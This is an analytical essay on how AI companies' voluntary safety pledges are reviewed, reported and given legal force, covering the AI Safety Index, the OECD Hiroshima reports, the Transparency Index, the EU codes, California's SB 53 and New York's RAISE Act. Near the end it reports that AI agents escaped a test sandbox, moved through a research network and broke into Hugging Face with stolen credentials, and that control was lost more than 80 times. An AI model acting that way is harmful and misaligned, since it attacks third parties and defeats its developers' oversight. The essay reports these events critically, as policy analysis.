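In July 2026 several news outlets, including WBUR in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), reported that an outside review had found the leading companies backing away from their safety commitments. The review was the summer edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the index about twice a year.

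The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications, and the rest from journalism, outside tests and a questionnaire that five of the nine answered. Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall grade.

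The reviewers had no access to internal records. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It left out how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little about it. The third-party review draws on what companies say and publish, and on some tests of their products, so it can't confirm that a company followed its framework. The institute also relied partly on the companies to establish whether the frameworks were in operation. Anthropic, for instance, reported in the questionnaire that it had put most of its policy into practice.

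The main finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the same companies were publicly calling for a pause at the time, though none promised to go first. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

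The grades are harder to interpret. The table compares the July grades for safety frameworks with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Frameworks, December 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D- |
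| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not included | F | F |

Anthropic's framework grade rose in the same edition in which a reviewer blamed its retreat for undermining the other companies' frameworks. Meta's grade also rose, although the reviewers thought it too had backslid on pausing. Grades can rise despite such retreats because the four framework indicators measure how well a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, not whether its framework is weaker than the previous one. A company can improve on all four by writing a more detailed document with regular reports and named officers, even if it removes the sentence that would have required it to pause.

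Small changes in the overall grades also mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 needed for a C+ (one passage in the full report still gives it a C+). Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators on current harms and the panel of reviewers changed slightly, so the 0.03 drop could easily have nothing to do with OpenAI's behaviour.

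Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add. These objections have some force against the grades, which depend on what the reviewers think matters. They have less force against the finding on pause pledges, because the old and new clauses are public and readers can compare them.

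The reviewers also looked at who may decide that a model is safe enough, and whether anyone outside the company checks that it followed its own rules.

| Company | Who decides | Outside check of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yearly review of procedures |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, who can overrule the internal safety group. A board committee can reverse them | Audits of security controls only |
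| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | None described |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | None described |
| xAI | Not specified | None described |

Only Anthropic promises an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its framework, and that review will not cover whether the results were safe. At the other companies, the people who decide that a model has met the company's standard may also be the ones who claim that the company kept its promise.

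### How a weaker framework produces perfect compliance

A review of compliance normally compares a company's behaviour with the framework in force at the time. Suppose a framework has ten promises and the company keeps eight, for 80% compliance. If the company then deletes the two promises it broke and changes nothing else, the next review will find 100% compliance. If it later deletes two of the promises it had been keeping and stops doing what they required, it will still score 100%, although it now does only 60% of what it originally promised.

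Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted finishing one set of tests three days late. A new version of the policy published at the same time extended the interval to six months, because Anthropic thought that frequent deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests. Anthropic may well be right, and a three-day delay hardly matters, but under the new policy the same tests could have finished almost three months later than they did without breaching it.

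Companies can have good reason to revise their frameworks. The first versions dealt with dangers that nobody knew how to measure, and a company that never changed its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned. To tell a correction from a weakened commitment, a reviewer can start by checking whether the new version allows anything the old one forbade. Excluding some insiders from the security standard does, as does dropping persuasion from the tracked risks. The reviewer can then judge whether the company's reason for the change is good enough.

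To do this, the reviewer needs every past version, with its dates. Without them, even careful reviewers can make mistakes. The Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic's yearly outside review "a positive change from previous commitments", but Anthropic had already promised this in the October 2024 version of its framework. Internet archives often preserve old versions, but a company can make the reviewer's work easier by keeping them all on its own site, as Anthropic does.

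A change log helps only if it is complete. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that its list of changes left out an important one. OpenAI would no longer have to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those trained further for a particular purpose) unless it planned to release the weights. Such tests can show how dangerous a model becomes when someone adapts it for harm. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must now keep a log explaining how and why they changed their frameworks.

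The length of notice also matters. Anthropic had promised to publish changes before they took effect but had not said how far in advance. In May 2025 it published a weaker security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the model it applied to. If the policy had required 60 days' notice for any change that loosened a safeguard, the older standard would still have applied on the day of the release. Anthropic would have had to meet it, delay the model or openly break its promise. It could still have argued that the change was minor, but it would have had to do so while the stricter rule was in force.

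None of these methods would reveal that a company had kept its framework's wording but changed its interpretation. OpenAI, for example, could require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk in every version of its framework, yet accept weaker safeguards as sufficient each year. To detect this, a reviewer would need a dated record of each decision, including the test results, the safeguards and any objections from staff. An auditor with confidential access to that record could compare how the company applied the same wording to successive models.

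## The Hiroshima reports and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Finding out whether companies are becoming more open requires collecting the same information from the same companies repeatedly. A single review, such as Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, can't show a trend. Two programmes try to track companies over time. In one, companies answer a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In the other, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academics score companies on 100 indicators.

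### The questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit. That December, its ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct, which encourages AI developers to take 11 actions, such as reducing risks and reporting publicly on their systems. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies were applying the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025.

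The first version has 39 questions in seven areas:

1. identifying and evaluating risks (8 questions);
2. managing risks and securing information (8);
3. publishing information about AI systems (5);
4. governance and handling of incidents (8);
5. helping users to recognise AI-generated content (2);
6. research on safety and societal risks (4);
7. benefits to society, such as education (4).

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report at least once a year. OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. On the web page that lists the reports, the OECD goes further and says it does not "review, screen, verify, or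 redact" what companies submit.

The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its own report. This is a real but mild sanction. Because the OECD doesn't check the answers, it would have to rely on someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, to discover the problem.

### Who has reported

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 between January and 19 November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Cohere joined in 2026. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not reported again by 19 November 2026. Meta, Mistral and xAI have never reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't either, but the rules on eligible countries probably exclude Chinese companies.

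Of the 25 organisations that reported in the first year, 16 reported again. The other nine had all gone more than a year without a new report. Several of them are small, and one, TELUS Digital, has a parent company that did report again, so a missing report does not necessarily mean that an organisation has withdrawn from reporting.

The total rose from 25 reports to 35 because 19 newcomers joined. Most of them are not AI developers in the usual sense. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. The OECD had opened the 2026 version to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build them. This may well be useful to the newcomers, but the higher total doesn't mean that frontier developers have become more open.

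### Two answers to one question

The third question is how companies test whether a model is fit to leave development. The table compares the information in the answers from Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The two companies submitted their reports within ten minutes of each other.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
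|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | Not in the answer | Outside experts, automated tools, the American and British AI safety institutes, and the testing organisations METR and Apollo |
| Scale | Not in the answer | For GPT-4o, over 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages |
| Time allowed | Not in the answer | For GPT-4o, "several months" with various versions of the model |
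| Result that would stop a release | Not in the answer | Not in the answer |

Anthropic's whole answer is a sentence directing the reader to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Of its 39 answers, 36 refer the reader to the Hub, most without adding anything. This satisfies the OECD, since the company has answered each question and the links work, and it saves Anthropic from writing the same thing twice. But an annual report is supposed to preserve what a company was disclosing at the time, and Anthropic can update the Hub whenever it likes. A reader who follows the link in 2026 may not find what the company was disclosing in April 2025.

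OpenAI's answer is much more informative, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models more thoroughly than Anthropic does. The only model it covers in detail is GPT-4o, which OpenAI selected. OpenAI reportedly rushed GPT-4o's internal testing into a single week, which its questionnaire response doesn't mention. Both accounts could be true, because outside testers may have had early versions for months while OpenAI's own staff had little time at the end.

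Other reports are also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports from the first year, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models. Eight organisations wrote as developers of AI, six wrote as users, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Companies told the OECD that they hadn't been sure which approach it wanted.

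Scoring the reports would make them easier to compare, but it might drive away companies that take part voluntarily. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants, and according to Bogen and colleagues, a proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections.

### What the OECD made of the answers

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. It found that many organisations used red-teaming and AI-assisted tools to look for risks, and combined measurements with expert judgment. According to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, some organisations assessed risks to society as a whole, while others assessed the problems of a single application. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, attributes part of this variation to the questionnaire being unstructured and notes that many companies cited European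 law as an influence on their policies.

The OECD (2025) claimed more in its press release than its evidence supported. It said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", but it knew only that the companies had reported taking such steps. The release also referred to "growing" transparency efforts, although one round of reports can't show growth.

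In May 2026 the OECD introduced a second version of the questionnaire, in which several questions combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. OECD staff have since published two short analyses of the 31 reports submitted between June and September, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* announces a full report on submissions received by 15 January 2027.

The new format makes it possible to count answers. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of these 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. These figures show which practices are still uncommon. However, organisations can tick a box more easily than they can explain what they do, and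 the OECD does not verify either kind of answer.

### How the index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is named after foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition and compares it with the earlier two.

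Each edition scores companies on 100 indicators, usually for one flagship model. The 2025 edition has 34 indicators on the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much energy it used to train the model, and another is whether it names the outsiders who evaluated the model before release. Every indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a sufficient disclosure, so the scorers have less discretion than the experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute.

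In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company that discloses nothing on an indicator gets no point. This rule is fairer here than in Wang and colleagues' study of promises, because the index is meant to measure disclosure.

The way companies take part has changed twice. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves, then sent companies their scores and let them object. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. In 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

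| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, substantially revised |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | The companies for seven reports, the researchers for six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the index, but has never submitted a Hiroshima report. A company's absence from the OECD's list is therefore poor evidence that it is secretive. At the low end, xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one.

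The index also gives a different impression of Anthropic and OpenAI than their Hiroshima answers do. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, plus some others. The two exceptions concerned bug bounties and the retention of users' data. Anthropic looks uninformative in the questionnaire because it put its information elsewhere, while the index's researchers searched for it. This is a strong argument for having outsiders gather the evidence.

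### Why scores rose and then fell

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points between the first two editions, which used the same indicators. Much of the rise came from information that companies could submit for the first time in the second edition. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points.

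This is good evidence that asking companies for information can get them to publish it, but much weaker evidence that they started doing anything differently. For example, several companies gained points on the treatment of data workers by clarifying that they didn't use any, which was presumably also true in 2023, when they received no credit for it.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to explain because three things changed at once. The researchers added questions to the index on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also raised the standard for several existing indicators so that companies would have to disclose something useful, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The list of companies changed too, and some that had submitted a report in 2024 did not do so in 2025.

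Part of the fall in the average score comes from the change in which companies were included. The 13 scores in 2025 add up to 529, an average of about 41. Four companies received scores for the first time: xAI and Midjourney, with 14 points each, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, with about 60 between them. Without these four, the average is about 49 ((529 − 28 − 60)/9), so the newcomers account for roughly eight points of the fall. The remaining nine companies still can't be compared like for like with the 2024 group, because five companies from that edition are missing from the new one.

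The scores of individual companies are more revealing. Wan and colleagues list six that fell:

| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers |

All six companies faced the same new indicators, but Amazon lost two points and Meta lost 29. IBM must have gained at least ten, because no company had scored above 85 in 2024. The harder indicators may explain why most companies lost a few points, but they can't easily explain a fall as large as Meta's, unless Meta had earned an unusual share of its points on indicators that the researchers later tightened or removed. Mistral's score might be low because the researchers missed something, but Meta's can't be, since Meta wrote its own report. Wan and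 colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so part of a company's score reflects how much effort it put into the index.

Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these for its new flagship. The indicators on computing resources had hardly changed, so this was a real loss of transparency. Working out how much of the overall fall was real would require scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators too.

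The safest conclusion is that disclosure improved in 2024, when companies responded to a direct request, and that some large companies, especially Meta, have since become less open. The averages of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable.

### What neither programme measures

Both programmes measure what companies disclose, and only indirectly what they do. A few of the index's indicators record actions that outsiders can check, such as releasing a model's weights. For most of the others, a company earns the point with a description that nobody has checked against its internal records, and even a careless testing process could earn the point if the company described it in full.

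A high total is also weak evidence about safety in particular, because the indicators cover many subjects that matter for other reasons, including water use, the company's organisational chart and the pay of data workers. Two companies with 40 points each might have earned them on almost entirely different subjects.

Even where companies have become more open, the new information often isn't what a safety reviewer would most want. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises a review of 13 developers by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil society groups. The review found that more was known than ever about how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs, but not about how common harms and serious incidents were. Companies may not know this themselves, or may have good reason not to want it published.

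### Does repeated reporting improve behaviour?

Supporters of regular reporting argue that it improves companies' practices as well as making them more open. Filling in the form might lead a company to notice that nobody is responsible for handling incidents, for example, or a low score might embarrass it into hiring outside testers. Participants have told the OECD that they benefited internally, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues also think that the questionnaire may push companies with less mature procedures to improve them and help larger companies coordinate. These accounts are plausible, but they come largely from companies that chose to take part, and a company that found the exercise useless would have had little reason to say so.

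A proper test of whether reporting changes practice would measure what companies do in the same way before and after their first report, and compare the change with that at companies that didn't report. Suppose that companies in the programme gave outside testers an average of 10 days with each new model before their first report and 16 days afterwards, while companies outside the programme went from 8 days to 13 over the same period. The increase would be six days in the programme and five outside it, so the effect of reporting would be one day.

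Even that estimate would assume that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. They might not have, because companies already planning to improve may be more willing to report. There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical firms in King and Lenox's study. The estimate would compare perhaps four companies that have reported every year with three that never have, so one unusual company could determine the result. It would also require access to dated testing records from before 2025.

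Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for either programme. The index comes closest, since it has scored six companies in all three editions, but it tracks only their disclosure. It also lacks a comparison group, because the researchers score major developers whether or not they cooperate. The best-supported claim is therefore only that the 2024 edition led companies to publish information, and whether it made any of their models safer is unknown.

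Companies may also learn to answer the index's questions without becoming more open in general. Scores rose when companies could prepare for indicators they had already seen, then fell when the list changed. This is consistent with gaming but doesn't prove it, because harder questions would also have lowered the scores of companies that weren't gaming the index. If the researchers keep the indicators fixed, companies can prepare for them, but if the indicators change, nobody can tell whether a lower score means less transparency. The researchers could reduce both problems by keeping a core of unchanged indicators, replacing the others each time, and publishing separate scores for the two sets.

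Companies that care only about their score still have to publish something to raise it, and asking every company the same questions makes the remaining gaps easier to see. In 2025, for instance, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model that has already seen the test questions may look more capable than it is. A reader of any one system card might not have noticed the omission, but it is obvious when all 13 companies fail the same indicator. Outsiders could tell that AI21 Labs had stopped publishing its energy use only because the index covered it in both years.

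## European codes and California law: pledges backed by legal duties

If a company exaggerates in its Hiroshima report, the OECD can only remove it from a list. When a law requires the report, a regulator may be able to demand the underlying records and fine the company for misleading statements. The European Union, California and New York have given pledges some legal force of this kind, although companies still write much of what they must comply with.

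### The EU's disinformation code

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The code's 15 commitments covered subjects such as labelling political advertisements, closing fake accounts and giving researchers data. Each signatory chose the commitments that suited its services and reported on its own progress.

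These self-reports contained impressive numbers that were hard to use. Facebook, for example, reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019. The figure was worldwide, so a regulator in Slovakia couldn't tell from it how many of those accounts had targeted Slovak voters, or how many fake accounts were still active.

In 2020 the EU's media regulators, through their joint body ERGA, criticised the reports for being too general and giving too few figures for individual countries. They wanted legal oversight to replace pure self-regulation. The European Commission's assessment that September found that companies applied the code unevenly and lacked common definitions and agreed indicators of success. Researchers also had too little data to check what the companies reported.

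A new version in June 2022 dealt with many of these faults. Its 34 signatories could choose from 44 commitments, divided into 128 specific measures. Many of the measures came with a list of figures to report for each EU country. The largest platforms had to report every six months using a common template, which made gaps much easier to see. When the first reports came out in February 2023, the Commission singled out Twitter's for lacking data and giving no information on fact-checking, and Twitter left the code that May.

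In July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Signing is still voluntary, and breaking a commitment is not in itself illegal. But every year the largest platforms must hire an independent auditor, who checks the commitments they have made under such codes. The Commission can also take the code into account when deciding whether a platform has done enough about disinformation. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

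An auditor checks only the commitments a platform has accepted, so the platforms had a reason to accept fewer before the audits began, and several did. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop the commitments on fact-checking. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, compared the large platforms' new lists with those from 2022 and found that the platforms had cut the number of measures by almost a third.

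The approaching audits may not have been the main cause. Google argued that fact-checking did not suit its services, and American politics had changed. That same month, Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the European code did not apply. Still, a platform that already planned to abandon a commitment had good reason to do so before an auditor could examine it.

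In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for a deficient archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data. The code had covered both subjects, but the Act also made them legal duties, which still applied to X after it left the code.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU used a similar combination for AI. The AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

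Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Under the transparency chapter, signatories document how they built each model and give the information to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, when it asks. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A signatory with such a model must:

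- give the AI Office its safety framework, and explain any later changes to it;
- send the office a report on the model, with the test results and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, by the time of release;
- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

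The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but it has to give its reasons to an authority that can question them. The public sees much less, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, for instance, had not published a safety framework by June 2026. If its models are powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, it may have given one to the AI Office without outsiders knowing.

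The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

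By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It is therefore too early to judge whether the threat of fines has made the reports more accurate. Outsiders may find this hard to judge later too, because most of the reports are confidential.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, summarises these risks as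 incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

Developers also publish a report with each new model. A system card with the required information can serve as this report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, their assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

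The ban on false statements is the biggest change from the voluntary pledges. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework. The law, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, exempts statements that were made "in good faith" and were "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest and reasonable mistake is therefore not an offence, and a prosecutor has to address what the company knew and whether its belief was reasonable.

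The legislature added this exception late. A California Assembly analysis lists it among amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

SB 53 lets the state punish false reports but does little to help it find them. The law does not provide for routine inspections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

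### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models at this level, against behavior such as deceiving developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, and accused the company of breaking SB 53.

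OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

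Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right, because a framework does little to constrain a release if the company can settle what the framework means in the same document that announces the model. OpenAI could instead have amended the framework, which SB 53 allows at any time if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

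The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, but the accusation still shows how the law works. Under SB 53, a disagreement over one sentence could lead to a fine, and the company had to explain on the record how it read the sentence, whereas under a voluntary framework the dispute would have affected only its reputation. The episode also shows how vague drafting can protect a company, since an ambiguous promise lets it plausibly argue that it acted in good faith.

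### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened, largely from OpenAI's account. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages.

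The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

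SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes at that time, and that other developers may have had escapes they did not disclose.

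In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to improve their cybersecurity and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, said that such rules could protect the public but also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

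Two lawsuits followed. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the case a class action and links it to SB 53. But the passages of the suit quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) rely on other laws. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer crime statute. They also cite section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

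California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. He had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped.

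The title page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A misleading statement about safety could therefore be costly in California even if it concerned a purely voluntary pledge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation, so the penalty for 400 violations would equal the maximum for one under SB 53. Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI stop the harm and give up profits.

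OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces. This may be true, but it doesn't address the allegation that the company misdescribed its own testing. The court will have to compare OpenAI's assurances with what its staff knew and did at the time.

The investigation had already produced information that no voluntary report had. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He describes its replies to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Even a prosecutor with a subpoena may therefore have to go to court to see records that a voluntary reviewer can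 only request.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026.

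The table compares the two state laws with the EU's rules. The New York entries come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the safety framework | The AI Office, with a public summary if needed | The public | The public |
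| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's shorter deadline would probably not have brought the Hugging Face incident to the state's attention. Under the Act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a company could dispute. The Act allows a new state office to write further reporting rules, so New York could close this gap without passing another law.

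The office opened its registration site for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The public will learn little directly from the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). From 2028, the office will publish an annual summary without company names. California will do much the same from 2027. Readers will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not to compare a company's public claims with its record.

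### Pledges to the UK's Information Commissioner

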